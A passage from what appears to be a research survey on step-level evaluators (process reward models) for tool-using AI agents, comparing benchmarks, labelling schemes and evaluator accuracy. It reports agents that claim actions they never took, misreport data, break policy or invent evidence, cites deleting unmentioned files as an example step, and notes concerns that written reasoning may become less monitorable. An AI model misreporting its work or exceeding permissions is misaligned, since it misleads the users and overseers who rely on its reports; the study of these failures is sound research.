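| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% | 9.9% / 3.7% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% | 10.2% / 6.7% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% | 3.9% / 4.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% | 4.7% / 2.6% |

In BFCL, nearly two thirds of the steps in failed trajectories were correct. This figure is conservative because the error-propagation rule counts sound work on a false premise as incorrect. *ABSeeker* (2026) describes the same problem in search agents, which may find the right evidence in a trajectory that fails or discard useful evidence in one that succeeds.

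Even a low error rate per step can leave errors in many successful trajectories, because each trajectory has many steps. Successful τ²-Bench trajectories averaged 12.6 steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, about 65% of these trajectories (1 − 0.92¹²·⁶) would contain at least one error. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations among the reported successes in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They had GPT-5 check whether agents had broken company policy, misreported data, claimed actions they never took, or ignored what the customer wanted. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 27% to 78% of reported successes contained a violation. They also read 131 cases themselves and found that some of the problems came from the benchmark, which had contradictory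 reward signals and tasks that left out legitimate approaches.

Mathematics has this problem too. Among solutions with the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set. Mathematics differs more clearly from agent tasks in its failures, because a wrong answer almost always comes from a wrong step, whereas an agent can fail without taking one.

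Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. To measure how closely steps and outcomes are tied, they use the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all the step labels are known. That uncertainty is small in mathematics and larger for agents.

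Their experiment depends on that tie. They trained evaluators to label every step and predict the outcome, but rewarded only the outcome prediction. With one 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the F1 score on ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench, the share of trajectories in which the model correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but across their tests, learning to predict outcomes improved step judgments less on agent tasks than on mathematics.

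### How well models reproduce the labels

Fan and colleagues had 20 language models label the trajectories using the same instructions. The models were versions of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Each model read the complete trajectory, so it had more information than an evaluator would have while the agent was still working.

One measure, step accuracy, is the share of all steps on which the model's label matches the human one. The other, first-error accuracy, is the share of trajectories in which the model puts the first −1 on the right step, or correctly marks none. If everything from step 4 onwards is wrong in a ten-step trajectory, a model that marks errors only from step 5 onwards gets nine of ten labels right but misses the first error.

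| | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking (best of the small open models) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

By the same rough calculation as before, about 63% of all steps are +1, so a model that labeled every step +1 would get about 63% step accuracy. Most of the Qwen and Llama models scored lower. On the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

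The best closed model and the best Qwen model both gave +1 too readily. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. Fan and colleagues think this is because the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use the page it found.

Reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled trajectories raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. The 20 models in this test, including the one that scored 81.6%, are from an earlier generation, and today's may do better. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) applied the same three labels and the error-propagation rule to new trajectories, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels more often than GPT-5.4 did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to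 check agents' work, but against lists of criteria, so its scores can't be compared with these results.

An agent with a higher share of correct steps isn't necessarily better. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that produced the trajectories, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

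### Choosing the best of eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help choose among eight attempts at a GAIA task. Selecting by outcome takes the first attempt that the evaluator predicts succeeded. Two other methods take the attempt with the most +1 steps or the one with the highest share of them. A combined method first filters attempts by predicted outcome, then uses the step labels to choose among those that remain.

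| Evaluator | Outcome only | Combined | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

The combined method beat outcome-only selection with every evaluator. But the percentages are all consistent with a test of just 53 tasks, which would mean the gains range from one task to eight. Choosing the most common answer, which needs no evaluator, scored 49.1%, and only three of the five evaluators beat that with the combined method. At least one attempt was right in 77.4% of the tasks, so even the best evaluator failed to select a correct attempt in many tasks that had one.

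Scoring attempts by their number of +1 steps did worse than scoring them by their proportion of +1 steps, probably because a count favours long attempts. Both measures use only the +1 labels, so neither distinguishes a neutral step from a harmful one. The experiment therefore supports step labels in general but doesn't test the neutral label.

The same set-up shows what the error-propagation rule contributes. Fan and colleagues told three evaluators to judge each step independently instead, and repeated the combined selection:

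| Evaluator | With the rule | Without it | Difference in tasks, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% | −7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% | −3 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when an evaluator can reliably recognise how an error spreads. That makes sense, because a weaker evaluator that wrongly flags an early step will also mark down the rest of a good attempt. But two of the three differences are only two or three tasks, so most of the evidence comes from a single model.

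### Does a third label solve the problem or move it?

The five test steps give a mixed answer. The last column applies the AgentProcessBench criteria to each of them:

| Step | Sensible at the time? | Did it advance the task? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid address returns a 404 error | Yes | No | 0 |
| The agent repeats a search | Rarely | Rarely | 0, or −1 for repeating a failure |
| A sensible search finds nothing | Yes | Only by ruling something out | 0 or +1 |
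| The agent guesses the right answer | Not if the task needs evidence | Yes | −1 if it invents evidence, otherwise debatable |
| A well-formed call deletes the wrong file | Usually not | No, and it did damage | −1 |

The 404 error is clearly neutral. The deletion is incorrect, as it would be under a binary scheme. The other three are still open to dispute, but now over where neutral ends and correct or incorrect begins. In their error analysis, Fan and colleagues found that models had trouble telling acceptable exploration (0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from exhaustive searches that the task required (+1).

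The instructions to the models also conflict. They call for judging each step by the information available at that point, without hindsight. But they also allow a 0 for a false statement that no later step relies on, which the evaluator can only know by reading ahead.

Only roughly 3% to 10% of steps are neutral, depending on the benchmark and the outcome, but they call for different next actions. A score of 0 doesn't distinguish between them. After a 404 error, the agent should try another source. After a redundant summary, it should get on with the task, and after an ambiguous result, it may need more evidence.

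*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator for data-analysis agents that also uses three scores (1, 0.5 and 0), but it gives the middle score to correctable errors, such as a wrong file path that produces a helpful error message. In AgentProcessBench, invalid tool calls often count as the first error in a trajectory, so the same mistyped path could get the lowest score there.

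Adding this third score slightly improved the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' evaluator on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.9% when the evaluator chose among 16 attempts at each task, and from 36.7% to 37.1% when it chose among four.

More classes don't necessarily help either. *SeekJudge* (2026), an evaluator for agents that operate a computer, sorts steps into nine classes, each with its own score for reinforcement learning. But to compare its judgments with human labels, it collapses the nine into correct and erroneous, and counts a detour as correct if the agent recovers from it.

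A more promising approach is to have each score measure one thing, either by replacing the label with a number for progress or by scoring several qualities separately. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) does a limited version of this for customer-service agents. Its evaluator judges separately whether a step was correct and whether it was critical, meaning that it performed or enabled something the task's reward checks. A harmless but unnecessary lookup can then be correct without being critical. The evaluator needs the reference solution, so the method suits training better than live use.

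*MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to operate phones, labels each step reasonable or unreasonable and separately labels its impact positive, negative or neutral. With these labels, the step that hit the 404 error could be reasonable with neutral impact, and a lucky guess could be unreasonable with positive impact. But the instructions also require a reasonable step to "contribute to task completion", so an evaluator that followed them literally would have to label the 404 step unreasonable.

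## How evaluators trained on mathematics do on tool use, and whether binary labels are to blame

PRMs trained on mathematics are bad at judging tool calls. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of actions, one correct and one wrong. The three mathematical PRMs picked the correct action between 50.8% and 52.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

The result fits the claim that such models are unfit for agents, but it doesn't show that their binary labels are the reason. The models are also fairly small, and they trained on a different subject, learned to score much shorter steps, and had no practice using tool descriptions or outputs. Any of these could explain the scores.

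### How the pairs were made

Each item in ToolPRMBench contains the history of a task, descriptions of the available tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The 984 items come from four collections: BFCL, GTA (a test of general tool use), ToolTalk and ToolSandbox. Tasks in the last two take place in conversations with a user.

Li and colleagues obtained the wrong actions in two ways:

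- Offline sampling starts from a reference solution. A model sees the solution up to some step and proposes the next action. If its tool or key arguments differ from the reference, the two actions become a pair. The history is always correct, so the wrong action is an isolated slip.
- Online sampling lets a model attempt a whole task in BFCL or ToolSandbox. If the attempt fails, a language model finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected version. These pairs come from realistic failures, but the labels depend more on the annotating model.

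A task can have several good solutions, so an action that differs from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. Li and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the supposedly correct action in each pair was strictly better than the other. They kept a pair if all three models judged it better, dropped the pair if none did, and had people check some of the split votes. Human judgments matched the labels on 96 of 100 pairs sampled after this filtering.

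### Near chance on average

The table shows how often a selection of the models chose the correct action, in per cent. The test set has 445 pairs, and the average gives the four collections equal weight.

| | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Llemma-7b-prm | 41.5 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 60.8 | 52.8 |
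| Web-Shepherd | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tool-use pairs | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |

The first three models are the evaluators trained on mathematics. Web-Shepherd is a PRM for web navigation, and Qwen3-4B is a small general model with no evaluator training except where the table indicates it.

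With a test set of this size, an average within about five points of 50% can't be distinguished from guessing. But the mathematical models weren't just guessing, because their results vary too much between collections. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7% on the 118 GTA pairs, and guessing would almost never give a score that low. It must have responded to some difference between the two actions that had little to do with correctness, perhaps their length or wording.

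### A file in the wrong directory

One pair from BFCL shows what such an evaluator has to detect. An agent finds files with "test" in their names at a user's request, and the user then asks it to copy the images and text files into a directory called backup_tests. The wrong action calls the copy command, cp, with the files' paths. This would work on an ordinary computer, but in this simulated file system cp only accepts a source and a destination in the current directory, so the correct action is to change directory first with cd.

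To choose correctly, an evaluator has to apply the rule for cp and track the agent's current directory. The copy command looks better because it matches the user's request, while changing directory looks like a detour. Li and colleagues present choosing the copy command as a common kind of mistake, in which the agent understands the request but breaks a constraint of the tool.

A binary label is enough for this case, because changing directory is correct and the premature copy is incorrect. An evaluator that gets it wrong either doesn't know how the tool works or doesn't apply what it knows, and a finer scale wouldn't supply that knowledge.

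### When a bad evaluator is worse than none

Li and colleagues tested whether these scores matter in practice by using different models to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Models that did better on the pairs improved the agent's results more. Models that scored below 50% often made the results worse than using no evaluator.

If one of two candidates is right, choosing at random succeeds half the time, but an evaluator as accurate as Qwen2.5-Math-7B was on GTA would succeed only 30% of the time. Two of the three mathematical models scored below 50% on both GTA and BFCL, so an agent would probably have been better off without them.

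### Is mathematics the problem?

Other models of similar size do about as badly as the mathematical ones. Web-Shepherd, which learned from agents, averaged 49.2%, and the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 49.4%. The mathematical models have about 7 billion parameters, and of two general models with 8 billion, Qwen3 scored higher than them (53.7%) and Llama 3 scored lower (44.8%). Training on mathematics therefore doesn't seem to have done much harm, although it didn't prepare the models for tool use either.

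Scores clearly rose with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 43.9% with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.0% with 14 billion. Llama 3 improved more slowly and reached only 53.6% with 70 billion.

Suitable training mattered more than size. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 542 pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox in three ways. One version learned to name the better action directly, and another to write a short explanation first, imitating GPT-5 Mini. The last used reinforcement learning with GRPO, and its reward was 1 for picking the correct action and 0 otherwise. GTA and ToolTalk supplied no training pairs, so they show how well each version handles unfamiliar tools:

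| | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Trained to answer directly | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Trained to explain, then answer | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 92.3% |

The two versions that learned by imitation improved on familiar tools but got worse on unfamiliar ones. The version that answered directly fell almost to chance on the unfamiliar tools, even though all its training was on tool use. Since an evaluator can fail to transfer even between sets of tools, the failure to transfer from mathematics is less surprising.

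The version trained by reinforcement learning did well on both, although its reward had only two values. This is the best evidence in ToolPRMBench that coarse supervision doesn't prevent a model from judging tool calls. The evidence is limited because the model learned to compare two actions rather than judge one. A comparison carries different information, because it can show which of two acceptable steps is better. ToolPRMBench has no such pairs, since one action in every pair is meant to be wrong.

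### The odd results on BFCL

The trained 4-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on average, but its lead depends on BFCL. Without that collection, the averages would be 84.5% for GPT-5, 84.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for the trained model. The larger models were also well ahead on the tools the trained model had never seen.

All ten general models in the test scored below 50% on BFCL. This is hard to reconcile with the filtering, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three models that approved the pairs. They had usually agreed that the designated action was strictly better, but picked it less than half the time when they had to choose for themselves.

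The wording of the filter's question may have biased the answers by naming the action that was supposed to be better. Pairs with split votes may also have been more common in BFCL. Or the labels may follow conventions in the reference solutions that a model can learn from examples but can't infer from the tool descriptions. In that case, part of the increase from 30.1% to 86.4% after training would come from familiarity with the benchmark rather than better judgment.

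The filtering could have affected the other collections too. It kept only the pairs that three large models agreed on, which removed pairs that such models find hard and probably favours them in the test.

### Two values, but made for tool calls

Some evaluators keep binary labels and change what the label applies to. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, score each tool call after its output has arrived. For training data, DeepSeek-R1 answered questions with a search tool, then reread each complete trajectory and gave two verdicts on every call:

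- Necessity is 1 if the call made real progress towards the answer.
- Quality is 1 if the query was clear and asked for the right thing.

A call is labeled 1 if it was judged both necessary and well made, and 0 otherwise. Human annotators checked 100 trajectories and put the accuracy of each judgment at 89%.

A Tool-call Reward Model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 of these trajectories, was good at choosing among attempts. On HotpotQA, a single attempt was right 24.5% of the time. Using the model to choose among five attempts raised accuracy to 32.9%, while taking the most common answer gave 25.3% and a perfect choice would have given 37.5%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was not in the training data, the model raised accuracy from 11.7% to 17.7%, out of a possible 20.3%. In both cases it achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. Some of this gain may come from judging the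 answer instead of the searches, because each attempt's score also included the model's estimate of whether the final answer was correct.

Model size had a less consistent effect here than in ToolPRMBench. With the same training data, accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 30.7% for 1.5 billion, 32.9% for 3 billion and 28.9% for 7 billion. Ma and colleagues suspect that the largest model overfitted.

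They also tested what happens when the label measures only one of the two qualities. They used each version as a reward, alongside the reward for the final answer, to train a 3-billion-parameter agent, then averaged its accuracy over seven question-answering collections:

| Reward for each tool call | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, final answer only | 32.75% |
| Quality | 31.07% |
| Necessity | 32.29% |
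| Necessity × quality | 34.93% |

The agent rewarded for quality alone made almost four searches per question, compared with fewer than three for the agent rewarded for both. It had learned to write good queries but not to judge whether a search was needed. All three step labels are binary, yet they led to results almost four points apart, and two of them did worse than no step label. What a label measures therefore matters even when all the labels are binary.

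The combined label still loses information. One agent had to find the nationality of Bill Dvorak's fifth cousin but searched for Dvorak's own. Another wrote a program to multiply four small numbers that it could have multiplied without one. Both calls got 0, although the first looked up the wrong person and the second was merely unnecessary. A slightly vague query also gets 0 for quality, even if it would probably return something useful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this binary scheme may be too simple for tasks where usefulness has several aspects.

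### True or false in scientific work

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator for agents that solve problems in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. The agents search the web and run Python code, often with specialist libraries for analysing molecules or proteins. Each step is a record with separate fields for the reasoning, the tool type, the call and its output, but its label is only true or false.

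The labelling has two stages. The first marks a step false if its code crashes or runs for more than 300 seconds, or if its search returns nothing. The second marks a remaining step true only if enough rollouts from that point reach the right answer, and a language model also checks the choice of tool, the arguments and the use of the output. A sensible search that finds nothing is therefore labelled false, the same as a badly written one.

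Zhao and colleagues report that models judge steps with tool calls much less accurately than other steps, as measured by the F1 score for identifying correct steps. But F1 tends to be lower when the steps to be identified are rare, and only 27% of the tool steps are correct, compared with 78% of the others. Random guessing therefore produces nearly the same gap.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of two shares: the correct steps that a model accepts and the incorrect steps that it rejects. Guessing scores 50% however common correct steps are. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall:

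| | F1, tool steps | F1, other steps | Balanced accuracy, tool steps | Balanced accuracy, other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 60.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.6% | 76.9% | 63% | 62% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 53.4% | 82.9% | 68% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9% | 78.6% | 70% | 73% |
| Sci-PRM | 56.2% | 83.3% | 70% | 73% |

Most of the gap disappears. Sci-PRM started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged both kinds of step about equally well, and the training improved its judgment of both. This is further evidence that a model can learn to judge tool calls from binary labels. But Sci-PRM did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, so special training isn't the only way to reach that level.

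Sci-PRM also helped choose among solutions. On ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, a single solution was right 60.1% of the time, the most common of eight answers 64.7%, and Sci-PRM's choice 66.2%.

In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly judged 51% of tool steps from a set of biology tasks, and 86% when it could also run the code. Running the code took nearly five minutes per case on average, mostly spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM reached 76% in under a second without running anything. So supplying the missing result helped the untrained model more than training did. The comparison favors execution, though, because a step that crashes is false by definition. And since about 75% of these steps are false, Sci-PRM's 76% is hardly better than calling every step false.

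### Agents that operate a computer

Two benchmarks apply binary labels to agents that work through screenshots, clicks and typing. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has 346 labelled actions, 182 good and 164 bad. A good action raises the chance of success and a bad one lowers it. The benchmark also defines a third category, redundant actions, which leave the chance unchanged, but it largely leaves them out because annotators couldn't identify them reliably and they do less harm. It concentrates on key actions, meaning good ones that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable.

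CUAStepBench, from *SeekJudge*, labels each of its 5,634 steps, which come from 278 tasks in 177 applications. Only about 500 of the steps are errors. A model that called every step correct would be right about 91% of the time, so the benchmark reports F1 for finding the errors. Its tasks are also unusually hard to judge, because *SeekJudge* selected those where the screenshots didn't clearly show whether the agent had succeeded.

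Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, tested an evaluator on both. Like *HISR*, it first groups the steps of a trajectory by sub-goal. It then judges separately whether each action worked and how much it contributed, on six levels from "harmful" to "milestone". It judges each group similarly and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. To compare the scores with the binary labels, Shang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as good.

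The evaluator needs no special training. It uses an existing open model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the same model can be tested with simpler methods. On CUARewardBench, the results were:

| How Qwen3.6-27B judged the actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt for judging a single step | 67.3% |
| Standard prompt for judging the whole trajectory | 70.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over three attempts | 73.4% |
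| New method, in fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.4% |
| New method, with the whole trajectory as one group | 75.4% |
| New method, grouped by sub-goal | 81.2% |

The last three rows use the same graded scale and differ only in how they group the steps. Grouping by sub-goal scored about six points higher than using a single group and eight points higher than using fixed windows, so the choice of context matters a lot. The vote over three attempts used slightly more computation than the new method, so extra computation cannot be the main explanation for the new method's advantage.

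The graded scale's contribution is less clear, because Shang and colleagues removed several parts of their method in turn but never replaced the six levels with binary labels. Their cutoff also removes most of the scale's detail. For example, a successful exploratory action scores at most 0.4, so it counts as bad, just as harmful actions do.

Shang and colleagues examined the 65 actions that their evaluator misjudged. The most common cause was insufficient knowledge of the application, at 41.5%. In one case, the evaluator accepted the password manager as the place to change cookie settings. As in the file-copying case, it had to know what the tool allowed. Misread screenshots accounted for another 23.1%, including a case where the evaluator took 3/1/2024 to be later than 12/1/2024. Neither kind of mistake has much to do with how many values a label can take.

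The same method did much worse on CUAStepBench, with an F1 of 40.1%. It found 57% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were errors. On CUARewardBench, its F1 for bad actions would be about 79%. Much of the difference arises because errors are rarer on CUAStepBench. If the evaluator could tell good actions from bad as well as it did on CUARewardBench, but only 9% of the steps were errors, its F1 would fall to about 50%. The remaining ten-point drop is probably due to harder steps.

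Larger models did somewhat better. *SeekJudge* reached 45.7% by combining DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. But the human labels are binary, so neither this result nor Shang and colleagues' shows whether finer classes help.

### What remains for the binary label to explain

The evidence separates some of the possible causes. Training data matters, because Qwen3-4B went from chance to 78.6% after training on tool-use pairs, though some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark. Model size matters among general models, and the grouping experiment shows that context does too.

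The effect of the scoring unit is less certain. ToolComp, whose PRMs also learned from binary labels, found that scoring whole agent steps worked better than scoring their parts. But nobody has varied only the length of the steps used to train a mathematical PRM, so the experiments can't show how much of its failure on tool calls comes from training on short steps.

Binary labels probably don't explain the near-chance scores on ToolPRMBench, since a model trained with a two-valued reward did well on the same test. That result doesn't show that two values are enough, because ToolPRMBench pairs a correct action with a wrong one and so avoids the cases where a binary label should be weakest. CUARewardBench also avoids them, by leaving out most redundant actions. The closest to a direct comparison is in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, where a data-analysis evaluator gained little from a third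 score.

A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same agent steps, one with binary labels and the other with graded labels. It would then compare how well they pick the better of two acceptable actions, such as a search that would settle a question and one that would only narrow it down. If the copy trained on graded labels did no better, that would cast doubt on the fourth premise of the case against mathematical PRMs.

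## The qualities of a tool-using step and how to score them

A graded label is still a single number, and an agent step can be good in one way and bad in another. Ma and colleagues' evaluator judges necessity and quality separately, and *PRInTS* names three factors. A fuller list has ten:

| Quality | Question | Good example | Bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Does the task require a call at this point? | Looking up today's exchange rate | Searching for the number of days in a week |
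| Tool | Is this the right tool? | Projecting a population in Python | Searching the web for the result of a long multiplication |
| Arguments | Do the inputs match the agent's intention? | Entering a growth rate of −0.0051 | Entering +0.0012 instead |
| Preconditions | Is everything in place for the call to work? | Changing directory before copying a file | Copying it from the wrong directory, as in the ToolPRMBench case |
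| Reading | Did the agent understand the last observation? | Taking both rates from a page that gives both | Overlooking one of them |
| Information sought | Would the result help to settle the task? | Looking up two people's birth dates to see who is older | Looking up their heights |
| Plan | Do the intended next steps lead to an answer? | Collecting the figures, then calculating | Calculating before the figures are known |
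| Support | Do the agent's claims rest on evidence? | Giving a founding year that a page stated | Giving one that no page stated |
| Permissions and side effects | May the agent do this, and what else will change? | Deleting the draft the user named | Deleting a file the user never mentioned |
| Cost | Is the result worth the time, money and calls? | Opening the one relevant page | Opening twenty pages for a fact on the first |

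An evaluator can judge all ten before the tool runs, because the last observation is the result of the previous call.

Some of these qualities need finer distinctions. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) consider a search valuable if it narrows down what is uncertain, gathers relevant evidence and guides later exploration. On efficiency, *Efficient Agents* (2025) instructs its evaluator to penalize exact repetitions heavily but variations that bring progress only slightly.

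The qualities can also conflict. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on preparing training data for coding agents, describes a tension between making well-grounded progress and keeping the trajectory short. Careful exploration takes more steps, but shortening the trajectory aggressively encourages unsupported leaps.

### One search, scored on every quality

In the Japan task from ToolComp, the agent's second search was for the death rate, which its first had already returned. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the second search scores as follows:

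| Quality | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 0 | The agent already has the death rate. |
| Tool | 1 | A search engine is a sensible way to find one. |
| Arguments | 1 | The query asks for the death rate. |
| Preconditions | 1 | A web search needs nothing else in place. |
| Reading | 0 | The agent overlooked the figure of 11.7 per 1,000. |
| Information sought | 0 | The result can only repeat a known figure. |
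| Plan | 0 | The agent still lacks the population and should look for that next. |
| Support | – | The step makes no new factual claim. |
| Permissions and side effects | 1 | Reading a public page changes nothing. |
| Cost | 0 | The agent spends a call and gains nothing. |

The search has four of the nine qualities that apply, so its average score is 0.44. But all five zeros come from a single mistake, the agent's overlooking the death rate.

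If the agent had wanted to check the Wikipedia figure against another source, most of the zeros would become ones, but only its reasoning would show that intention. A scorer can judge that reasoning only if the agent writes it down, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes researchers' concern that changes in training or further scaling could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

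### Criteria fixed before the agent starts

A checklist for the task can make the qualities explicit. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained an evaluator for web agents that writes one. For a request to buy a well-reviewed camera under $200, the checklist might be to find the cameras, filter by price, sort by rating and add one to the basket. The items are deliberately coarse so that an agent can satisfy them in different ways.

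For each proposed action, the evaluator writes feedback and then judges every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's score is the average over the items. If the agent has found the cameras and is about to set the price filter, the four items might score 0.95, 0.5, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.36.

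Kim and colleagues tested the evaluator on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. At each step GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions, and the evaluator chose one:

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.64% |
| GPT-4o-mini without a checklist | 15.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% |

The checklist turned GPT-4o-mini from a harmful evaluator into a roughly neutral one, and training added another ten points. But this kind of checklist mainly measures how much of the task is done, so it can undervalue a step that only prepares for progress. For example, Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. It also invented checklist items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have.

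Another option is to apply the same principles to every task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks*, call their method Principle Process Reward (PPR). It gives the evaluator three main principles for judging a search agent's step:

- The agent takes the right information from the search results.
- Its search query is right.
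- It makes the right decision about whether to search.

The evaluator chooses which principles to apply, writes an analysis, and ends with the points earned and the maximum possible. A score of 4 out of 6 becomes 0.67.

The published examples show that the principles leave a lot to the evaluator's judgment. An agent that repeated a failed search about the plants *Echium* and *Oxydendrum* got 0 out of 6. Another agent searched for the location of a roller coaster, found the answer, then ran a second search that returned the same document. The second search got 3 out of 3 because the evaluator treated it as confirmation. A third agent claimed without evidence that the singer King Diamond, who is Danish, was born in Germany. The evaluator accepted the claim but took off points for the agent's query, which was just the word "query".

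Even so, the principles made a large difference when Xu and colleagues used the scores to train a 3-billion-parameter agent. On three question-answering collections, the agent averaged 49.1% with the principles and 35.5% without them. An agent rewarded only for its final answers averaged 42.9%, so step scores without stated principles were worse than no step scores. The evaluator was right only 61.3% of the time on a benchmark where about half the steps were good, up from 59.0% before its training.

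### Faults a program can find

Some faults are visible in the agent's actions alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, studied 4,000 trajectories in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs. They turned each trajectory into a graph of its actions, had a program search the graphs for suspicious patterns, and read a 15% sample to see which patterns were real inefficiencies. They ended up with nine, which fit the list of qualities roughly like this:

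| Quality | Inefficient patterns |
|---|---|
| Need | Viewing the same file again; scrolling through overlapping parts of a file |
| Plan | Entering the wrong directory and backing out; looking through a series of files without editing them; undoing an earlier successful edit |
| Arguments and preconditions | Replacing text that isn't in the file; replacing text that appears in several places; replacing text with itself |
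| Cost | Repeating failed edits to the same file |

In an extreme case, an agent ran text-replacement commands on one file 183 times, without success, until it reached its cost limit.

Checking for these patterns takes less than ten milliseconds and doesn't need a language model, so a program can do it while the agent works. Liu and colleagues tried this on 86 tasks where the agent had shown such problems in repeated runs. When the program found a pattern, it sent the agent a message and, where possible, undid the steps. This removed the problems in 94.1% of cases and raised the share of bugs fixed by 11.9% on average.

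The program can't judge reasoning, so it can't detect a misread result or an unsupported claim. The patterns it finds also don't always indicate a bad step. Backing out of a wrong directory is less efficient than never entering it, but it is the right next step once the agent is there. Extra work can also be useful. Claude Sonnet 4 had more complex trajectories than weaker models partly because it gathered more context and ran more tests, and none of the patterns that the program flagged during testing was inefficient.

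### Criteria that depend on the step

Most steps don't involve all ten qualities. The first search has no earlier result to interpret, for example, and a final answer has no query. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, deal with this by choosing the criteria according to the type of step. Their agents answer medical questions by searching a medical library, and the criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine:

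| Dimension | When it applies | One of its criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | First step | The agent states a specific clinical question. |
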